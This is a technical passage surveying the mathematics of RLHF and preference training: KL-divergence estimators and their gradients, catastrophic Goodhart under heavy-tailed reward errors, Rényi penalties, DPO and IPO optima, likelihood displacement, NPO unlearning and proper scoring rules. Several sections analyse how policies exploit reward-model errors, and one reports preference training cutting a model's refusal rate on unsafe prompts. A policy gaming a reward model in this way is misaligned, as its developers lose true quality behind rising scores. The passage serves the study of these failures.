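The policy's probabilities affect the divergence both by appearing in the log ratio and by determining how often each token is counted in the average. When developers put an estimator of the divergence in the loss, the software differentiates the formula at the sampled tokens but ignores the policy's effect on which tokens are sampled. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) points out that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even if the estimator is correct on average.

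For one token, the true gradient of the divergence is the average of

−log w · ∇ log π(token).

Differentiating k3 gives a different coefficient. Raising log π(token) by a small amount lowers w by w times that amount and raises −log w by the amount itself, so the gradient is

(1 − w) · ∇ log π(token).

Call the coefficient the force on the token. A positive force lowers the token's probability, and a negative force raises it.

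| Policy's probability relative to the reference | w | Force from k3 in the loss, 1 − w | Correct force, −log w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 10 times higher | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1.1 times higher | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.095 |
| Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times lower | 10 | −9 | −2.3 |
| 100 times lower | 100 | −99 | −4.6 |

The k3 force and the correct force are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. When a token has become much more likely than under the reference model, the k3 force levels off at 1 while the correct force keeps growing. When a token has become much less likely, the k3 force is many times too strong.

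On average, 1 − w is the gradient of the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref‖π), known as the forward KL. The forward KL averages over what the reference model would write, so it grows quickly if the policy stops writing those things but hardly changes if the policy starts writing something new.

For example, suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million under the reference model, every other answer has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. With the exact penalty, the optimal policy gives the rare answer a probability of about 2%. With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy is β · π_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and it gives the rare answer 90%. In a real run the policy might never sample that answer, so training might never find this optimum. But if the rare answer gets its reward because of an error in the reward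 model, the k3 loss does very little to stop the policy from giving it most of the probability.

When used as a loss, k1 applies a force of 1 to every token, whatever w is. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so k1 adds noise but no penalty. The force from k2 is −log w, which is exactly right, even though k2 underestimates the divergence. This makes k1 or k3 better for monitoring the divergence and k2 better as a loss.

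There are two common repairs. One is to subtract β times k1 from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, so that the policy-gradient update multiplies −log w by ∇ log π. The other is to multiply k3 by the probability ratio between the current policy and the policy that sampled the token. At the sampling policy, this adds k3 itself to the force, and

(1 − w) + (w − 1 − log w) = −log w.

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) propose this correction for freshly sampled tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a similar one for tokens from an older policy. According to the report, plain k3 does worst on tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference model.

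Subtracting k3 from the reward does not work, because the force is then k3 itself. k3 is large and positive for a token that has become too rare, so the penalty makes that token even rarer. At a tenth of the reference probability, the force is 6.7, but it should be −2.3.

### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers and varying β from 0.05 to 1. Each update used freshly sampled answers.

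| Estimator and position | Average force on a single token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best final accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong sign for rare tokens | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable, lower final accuracy |

When training with k1 in the loss remained stable, the results were close to those with no penalty, as expected from the zero average. The two stable methods, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, differed moderately. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B did 6% better (in relative terms) on mathematics with k1 in the reward, and 19% better on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. The Llama model gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%).

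Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the biased gradient, but the two stable methods also differ in another way. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that an early token affects what the model writes next, and hence the divergence at every later position. If the penalty is in the reward, an early token's update includes that later divergence. A separate penalty on each token in the loss would omit it even with the correct force. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from 1 − w.

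Moving the penalty into the reward also causes a problem in GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the KL term. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty's coefficient β, so a tiny β has the same effect as a large one. Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantages from the original rewards and add the future divergence afterwards. Shah and colleagues' experiments with fresh samples did not have this problem, because they only subtracted an average when computing advantages.

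Zhang and Ba reach nearly the opposite conclusion. For long reasoning, where rewards are reliable, they recommend putting a per-token penalty in the loss, and they found that forward KL generally beat the standard direction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a reference model that slowly followed the policy and a KL estimate that was exact for the most likely tokens. Average accuracy on seven test sets was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with the standard direction. Adding a term that spread out the policy's choices raised accuracy with the standard direction to 42.5%, which suggests that forward KL had helped mainly by keeping entropy high.

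An incorrect gradient for the stated objective can therefore still produce a good model. But these experiments rewarded correct answers, a much more reliable signal than a learned reward model, so they provide a lot of evidence about stability and accuracy but little about whether k3 protects a policy from reward-model errors.

The strong force on rare tokens caused trouble in diffusion language models. These models start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds, so they have no simple left-to-right token probabilities. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used an approximate log probability for the whole answer and computed a single w from it. If a 200-token answer's log probability has fallen by 0.05 per token, the total fall is 10, and the force from k3 is about −22,000 instead of the correct −10.

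When Ou and colleagues trained on Sudoku puzzles, the k3 estimate and its gradient occasionally spiked to extreme values, and the reward stayed low. Their log probabilities were noisy, and the exponential in k3 amplified that noise. With k1 in the loss, the reward rose at first and then collapsed to zero, while the estimated divergence fell below zero, which is impossible for a true divergence. Training with k2 was smooth and reached the highest reward. An ordinary language model computes w one token at a time, so it is less prone to spikes in k3.

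### Whether an exact penalty protects

Now suppose training applies the exact penalty. A small KL divergence can still allow a very large change in the probability of a rare answer. With about the same KL divergence as the 90% and 10% split above, the policy could raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 4%. If the reward model's score for that answer is far too high, the average reward rises a lot.

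Kwa and colleagues show that the tail of the reward distribution determines whether this can go on without limit. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true quality and X is the reward model's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. For example, the tail is heavy if that chance is 1/t³, whereas a normal distribution has a light tail.

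The theorem applies when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model. For any target M and any ε > 0, some policy then has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of all answers with rewards above t to c/t, for a constant c. These answers contribute at least c to the average, however large t is. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

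Here is the calculation for c = 10. The average reward rises by 10 or more in every row.

| Reward threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if the original chance is 1/t³ | KL cost for a standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |

In the last row, the policy answers as before 99.9% of the time. If the extreme rewards come from errors and true quality has a light tail, average quality barely changes. Raising β does not solve the problem, because the policy can still gain reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. The formula for the optimum is also undefined, since Z is infinite for every β.

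Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" means that heavy optimisation brings no gain in quality over the reference model, which is bad for a developer but not necessarily actively harmful. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find one, especially if an extremely rare answer has to be sampled before it can be reinforced.

The paper proves that if the error and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. Over-optimization would not occur under these conditions.

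To find out which case applies in practice, the paper examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a reference model's output.

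A search for token sequences that Starling would score highly found a best score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The sequence with that score was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13.4. Since this would raise the average reward by only 0.02, the KL penalty would easily prevent it. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so there could be another that scores higher and requires less divergence.

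### Errors that depend on quality

The positive result requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Readers of the argument objected that independence is implausible. An expert can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one, but may fail completely with a proposal written to manipulate experts. Such errors occur in a particular kind of output, which optimisation may favour, rather than as random noise across all proposals.

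Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably depend on quality, and give an example where this matters. In it, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1, and zero for all other answers. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails.

Now keep only the answers with a proxy reward of at least 10. An answer needs a quality of 10 to get there without an error, which almost never happens, so nearly all the selected answers are mediocre ones with large errors. Their average quality is about 0.6. If the same errors had applied to every answer regardless of quality, the average would be about 2.1. The reward model became more accurate on the best answers, and selection produced a worse result. With a higher threshold, the average quality approaches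 1 and never passes it. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but large errors combine most easily with qualities near the top of the range, so it is 1. Their point still holds.)

Dependence between the reward model's error and the true reward may also explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward fell under heavy optimisation, even though open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the two they measured. If they are right, the main danger for current RLHF is bad answers that the reward model overrates, and a KL penalty can only delay when the policy reaches them.

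### The Rényi penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log( E[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)] ) / (α − 1),

where the average is over the policy's answers. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the log of the average ratio, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the log ratio. A single enormous ratio has a much larger effect on the former.

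In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the KL penalty falls from 1.06 to 0.15 to 0.02 as the policy concentrates on rarer and more extreme answers. The Rényi penalty at α = 2 rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 13.8, so making the exploit rarer no longer reduces the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence D_α also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. They assume that, under the reference model, the probability that the reward differs from its average by at least t is at most 2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. A normal distribution has θ = 2, and values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. The bound on the increase grows like D_α^(1/θ), so heavier tails allow larger increases.

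This assumption excludes power-law tails such as 1/t³, because they eventually exceed any bound of that form. Order 2 still works in the example, since the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average reward whenever the reward's variance under the reference model is finite. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the same exploit again incurs little penalty. The right order therefore depends on the tail, which developers can't measure well in the region that matters.

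The theorem also limits only the proxy reward. It rules out unlimited inflation of the score, but true quality could still fall. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, prove a guarantee about the true reward itself:

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ) / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which equals exp(D₂) − 1. The result does not assume independence. If r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy has risen by 0.4, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.125. But over a long answer of 1,000 tokens, a Rényi divergence D₂ of 0.01 per token adds up to 10, which makes χ² about 22,000. With r still at 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

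Zhang and colleagues also tested the Rényi penalty in training. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and checked the results with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders from 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

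They found a similar pattern when they directly attacked a reward model's weaknesses by giving it the policy's token numbers without the prompt. Under the KL penalty, the reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and then levelled off.

Both experiments used β = 1 for every order. The Rényi divergence of a given policy never decreases as the order rises, so the same β gives a stronger penalty at higher orders. Some of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the policy closer to the reference model. Tuning β separately for each order would show how much.

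## Derivations: preference losses and losses with no finite optimum

The KL penalty limits the damage from errors in a reward model. The loss that trains the reward model also has a valid range, which depends on how often annotators' labels disagree. Many developers now apply the same loss directly to the policy. If each pair of answers has only one label, the loss can keep falling without ever reaching a minimum.

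### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives every answer a positive strength. It assumes that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If an answer's score r is the logarithm of its strength, that probability is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Developers fit the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for a comparison that A won:

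−log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)), where d = r_A − r_B.

This formula depends only on the gap d, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and may differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 6 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 4 on another.

As the gap widens, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(d), which is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.0003 at 8. A pair with a gap of 8 therefore has about 800 times less influence on training than a pair with a gap of 1. But the slope never reaches zero, so only comparisons that B won can stop the gap from growing. If A wins a share q of the comparisons, the average loss has a slope of σ(d) − q, and its minimum is at

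d = log(q / (1 − q)).

If annotators' labels are right 98% of the time, the best gap for an answer that everyone prefers is log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, and any larger gap is extrapolation. Widening the gap to 8 would raise the average loss from 0.098 to 0.160, because the loss on each mistaken label would be about 8.

This limit assumes that the network treats similar pairs alike, so that mistakes in the labels of some pairs limit the gaps on others. Most pairs have only one label, so q = 1 for each of them if the network can memorise every pair separately, and widening the gap always lowers the loss.

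### Treating the policy as a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the KL-regularised optimum, in which an answer's probability is π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Since Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Let h be the change in the log odds of A over B since the reference model:

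h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)).

The implied reward gap is then βh, and the DPO loss is −log σ(βh).

With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 3.9 requires h = 39, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about 8 × 10¹⁶. If both answers have 200 tokens, this only requires raising the log probability of A's tokens by an average of about 0.1 and lowering that of B's tokens by the same amount.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined the case where response A is always preferred to response B. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of A over B by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β), where q is the probability that A is preferred. When q is 1, this factor is infinite, so the optimal probability of B is zero. This is true for any finite β, however large, so the KL penalty has no effect on the optimum for that pair.

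Unanimous preferences are common in datasets, even though they are probably rare among people. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour the same answer about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues ran DPO on three possible answers, with one comparison for each pair, and one answer beat both others. After 18,000 steps, the policy had converged on the winner at every penalty strength they tried.

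"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that ordinary RLHF is partly protected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite even when the labels are unanimous. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### A finite target

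Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log odds. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log odds, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), rewards the win rate itself. For a comparison that A won, the loss is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))².

The loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β) and rises if h increases beyond that. The table shows the optimal probability of A when there are only two answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and A always wins.

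| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

If A wins a share q of the comparisons, IPO's optimal h for this pair is (2q − 1)/(2β). Increasing q from 98% to 100% raises it by about 4%, whereas DPO's optimal h goes from 3.9/β to infinity.

The drawback of the finite target is that applying the sigmoid to βh no longer gives a win rate. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which B beats A and C beats B, so IPO separates C from A by twice its target. Adding the consistent observation that C beats A should increase confidence in the ranking, but IPO reduces the separation to 1.33 times the target because it now applies the target to that pair too.

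### Rewards that grow without limit

Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which every answer appears in only one pair and the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately. They prove that h goes to infinity for every pair at the optimum, whatever β is. A larger β can only slow this down.

Any policy that gives the rejected answers zero probability and the preferred answers some probability, however small, reaches the minimum loss. Suppose the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B each start at 1%, and training lowers A to 0.01% and B to 10⁻⁴⁰. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.00025, although A is now 100 times less likely. Nearly all the probability is on answers that no annotator compared.

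Consider a simplified model that ignores word order, where the preferred answer is "the film was good" and the rejected one is "the film was bad". The shared words cancel in the loss, and with enough training, probability moves from the preferred answer to "good good good good". The more similar the two answers are, the faster the preferred answer loses probability.

Their main remedy is to bring back an explicit reward model and train βh to match the gap between its scores, which is finite because the scores are. They also tried adding a forward KL penalty. The penalty also gives a finite optimum in a simplified analysis, but it did not improve on matching a reward model in their summarization experiments.

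### Preferred answers that lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers become less likely on average even though the loss falls. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs.

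| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

The last case is harmless because the meaning stays the same. In the others, probability moved to words with the opposite meaning.

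Razin and colleagues attribute this to how a language model scores words. The network computes a vector from the text so far, and each word's score is the inner product of that vector with the word's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the network's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never".

For example, suppose the word vectors are (−2, 1) for No, (−3, −1) for Never and (2, 1) for Yes. The difference between No and Never is (1, 2). Adding this difference to the network's vector raises the score of Yes by 4, lowers the score of Never by 5 and leaves No unchanged. If the probabilities start at 85% for No, 10% for Never and 5% for Yes, they become about 24% for No, 0.02% for Never and 76% for Yes. The odds of No over Never rise from 8.5 to about 1,260, which lowers the loss.

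*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives a different explanation, an imbalance in the gradient. If A has a probability of 10% and B has 0.1%, the loss is 100 times more sensitive to a change in B's probability than to the same change in A's. But with respect to log probabilities, which are closer to what the network computes, the two derivatives are always equal in size and opposite in sign. The apparent imbalance depends on the choice of units, so similarity between the answers is a better explanation.

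Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only to refuse unsafe prompts, using pairs of its own answers, but its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal while raising that of a very similar one. The refusal rate did not fall when they kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, by a measure based on the model's internal vectors.

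Displacement also occurred with IPO. Its finite target limits how far apart the two probabilities move, but both can still fall. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often made models better at following instructions, so displacement may usually be harmless in that setting.

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Each answer then contributes π · log(π/π_ref), which is negative when π is below π_ref and lowest when π is about 37% of π_ref. In an ordinary KL divergence, the answers that gain probability would offset these negative terms, but here most of those answers are outside the penalty. At the optimum, an answer in the dataset falls to 37% of its reference probability or less unless its reward exceeds that of every answer outside the dataset. The DPO loss can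 therefore represent an objective that favours lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer.

### What DPO optimises under training constraints

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. In practice, the network's architecture and the number of training steps limit which distributions it can reach. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* that such limits can break DPO's equivalence with RLHF, because the log ratio that a restricted policy can reach need not represent the true reward. They propose deriving DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem instead, which gives it an interpretation that still holds under these constraints.

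*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes how DPO finds the closest approximation to the true reward that the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. The approximation can reverse preferences or lower the average reward.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose the reference model assigns probability 1/3 to each of the answers A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The policy has one parameter, θ. It multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), respectively, and then normalizes them. Let β be 1, and suppose annotators supply unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

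| Comparisons of A with B | Comparisons of A with C | Best θ for DPO | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.34 | 45% | −1.94 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.68 | 15% | −0.44 |

The reference model's average reward is −1.33. When most comparisons are between A and B, DPO makes the policy worse and ranks C above A, although A almost always beats C. RLHF with an accurate reward model would produce a negative θ in both cases.

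*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a poor reference model. Suppose the model makes answer B 1,000 times as likely as answer A, although A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy improves A's odds by a factor of 2.7, which leaves B about 370 times as likely. The paper concludes that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases. But the derivation needs only the reward gap to equal βh, which holds here, so with unrestricted policies and unlimited data both methods would still reach the same optimum. The paper's example does show that the DPO loss measures improvement over the reference model, so the loss can fall while the policy still prefers the worse answer.

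### Maximising cross-entropy

The loss from ordinary language-model training, −log π(y), can't fall below zero. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Reversing the sign of the loss makes training lower log π(y), which has no minimum, and the gradient grows towards its maximum size as p approaches zero.

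In gradient ascent unlearning, developers reverse the sign of the loss to make a model forget private or copyrighted text. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. Such a model would still give the text some small probability. Lowering the probability below that level brings the model no closer to the goal, but the objective continues to improve.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting and then ruined the model, which began to write gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), drops the preferred answer from the DPO loss and treats the text to forget as the rejected answer. The loss is the average over those texts of

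(2/β) · log(1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β).

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β).

This weight is 1 at the reference model. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.18 when the text is 10¹⁰ times less likely than under the reference model, and to 0.02 when it is 10²⁰ times less likely. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple logistic classifier, the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. To illustrate the difference with a simplified calculation, suppose a step with a weight of 1 lowers the text's log probability by 1, and β is 0.1.

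| Steps | Fall under gradient ascent | Fall under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to its loss having a lower bound, but the loss reaches that bound only when the text's probability is zero. The DPO loss also has a lower bound, and its implied rewards still go to infinity. NPO's fading weight slows the fall in probability but doesn't stop it.

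Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on a Llama-2 chat model trained on biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one trained without the forgotten biographies. When the model had to forget 5% of the data, only NPO-based methods met this standard. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data met it while largely preserving the model's other abilities.

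NPO's forgetting score levelled off after several epochs, but the fading weight may not fully explain this. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, so it can partly cancel a weight that shrinks for all the texts at once. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the learning rate during training, which would slow any method.

### Early stopping and noisy labels

The infinite optimum matters only if training gets close enough to it. Developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, and large gaps develop slowly because the loss's slope shrinks as the gap grows. Asadi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with several values of β and found that larger values gave smaller KL divergences, estimated from 32 sampled answers per prompt. At practical training lengths, β can therefore control how far the policy moves, even though it doesn't control the optimum.

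Fisch and colleagues' results also suggest that DPO does little harm in ordinary use when developers tune it. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, a judge model preferred DPO's answers over those of the starting model 64.2% of the time. The figure for their best alternative, which was trained to match several reward models, was 65.8%.

Noisy labels also help keep the optimum finite. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same optimal gap for DPO as for a reward model, with q as the probability that the noisy label favours A, so a 2% error rate again limits the gap to 3.9. But noise also distorts moderate preferences. If 90% of people prefer A and annotators mislabel one choice in ten, q is 0.82 and the optimal gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5.

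Both protections depend on the policy not fitting individual labels too closely. Early stopping is also hard to time, because the model can lose the preferred answers in similar pairs before it has learned much from more distinct ones. This is even harder in unlearning. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to forget 1% of the fictitious authors, forgetting peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed, and the best stopping point varied unpredictably between tasks.

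Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't prevent the probability of preferred answers from falling. Asadi and colleagues found that the combined log probability of the preferred and rejected answers fell sharply during DPO training. Any single answer is so rare that this can happen while the KL divergence barely changes.

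## Derivations: scoring rules for probability forecasts

The average Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted probability matches the share of annotators who pick the answer. A rule with this property for any event is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This holds only if the reported number is purely a forecast and does not change the outcome, and training can break either condition.

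### The log and Brier scores

Let q be the true chance of an event and p the reported probability. The log score, written as a loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better under both rules.

The expected Brier loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

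The first term on the right measures inaccuracy and is zero only when p = q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on p. The honest report is therefore the unique best one, which makes the rule strictly proper. The log score splits in the same way, with the KL divergence between the true and reported distributions as its first term.

Some natural scoring rules are improper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of rewarding forecasters with the probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q = 0.6 and reports p, the expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, so the best report is 1.

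### Near 0 and 1

| Probability given to what happened | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.998 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.999998 |
| 0 | Infinite | 1 |

The Brier loss never exceeds 1, so it barely distinguishes a rare event from a nearly impossible one. If the true chance is one in a thousand, reporting one in a million adds about 0.000001 to the expected Brier loss and about 0.006, or 6,000 times as much, to the expected log loss. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the log score to people who care about differences between very low probabilities.

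The log loss and the Brier loss also differ in how strongly they correct a confident mistake. Suppose a network computes p by applying a sigmoid to a score, and it outputs 0.999 for an event that does not happen (y = 0). The slope of the log loss with respect to the score is 0.999. The slope of the Brier loss is 2(p − y)p(1 − p), or about 0.002, so a gradient step on the Brier loss barely corrects the mistake.

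The log score's sensitivity is a drawback when recorded outcomes contain errors. If 1% of outcomes have the wrong label, an event that never happens will appear to happen 1% of the time, and an honest report of 0 will have an infinite expected log loss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that the true probability is then no longer the best report, and that moving extreme reports away from 0 and 1 improves the expected score. The best report under the Brier score also shifts to 1%, but reporting 0 instead increases the expected loss by only 0.0001.

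### What clipping does to the log score

Developers usually clip the log score to keep it finite, and the effect on incentives depends on how they do it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) clips reports to the range from 0.000001 to 0.999999 before scoring them. For a yes-or-no event, every report below one in a million therefore gets the same score. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but a forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion.

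Another method puts a floor under the probability of the outcome that happened and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to forecast news events, points out that a log score with such a floor is not exactly proper. With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster who reports certainty loses nothing when right and 6.9 when wrong. If the true chance is 99.8%, reporting certainty has an expected loss of 0.0138, while reporting 99.8% has an expected loss of 0.0144. Reporting certainty has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of being wrong is below about 0.27%.

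The distortion can be much larger with many outcomes. Suppose one outcome has a chance of 90% and a hundred others have 0.1% each. The floor means each rare outcome is scored as if it had been given a probability of 0.001, even if the forecaster reports less. Moving all the probability to the main outcome therefore doesn't change the loss when a rare outcome happens, and lowers it when the main one does. The expected loss is 0.69 for reporting the main outcome as certain and 0.79 for reporting the true probabilities.

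### Token probabilities as forecasts

Next-token training uses the log score as its loss, so a pretrained model's token probabilities are forecasts of how the text continues. When the text is a multiple-choice question followed by its correct answer, these probabilities are also forecasts of which answer is correct.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why such forecasts tend to be calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Suppose a model gives 70% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the average log loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. If the model can easily learn this adjustment, training should already have made it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss, but they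 assume that pretraining finds all the easy ones.

The argument extends to whole answers if the model can predict, before it starts generating text, how likely it is to give each one. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 evaluations by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and treating the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. When they reasoned step by step on mathematics, they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

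### Token probabilities as choices

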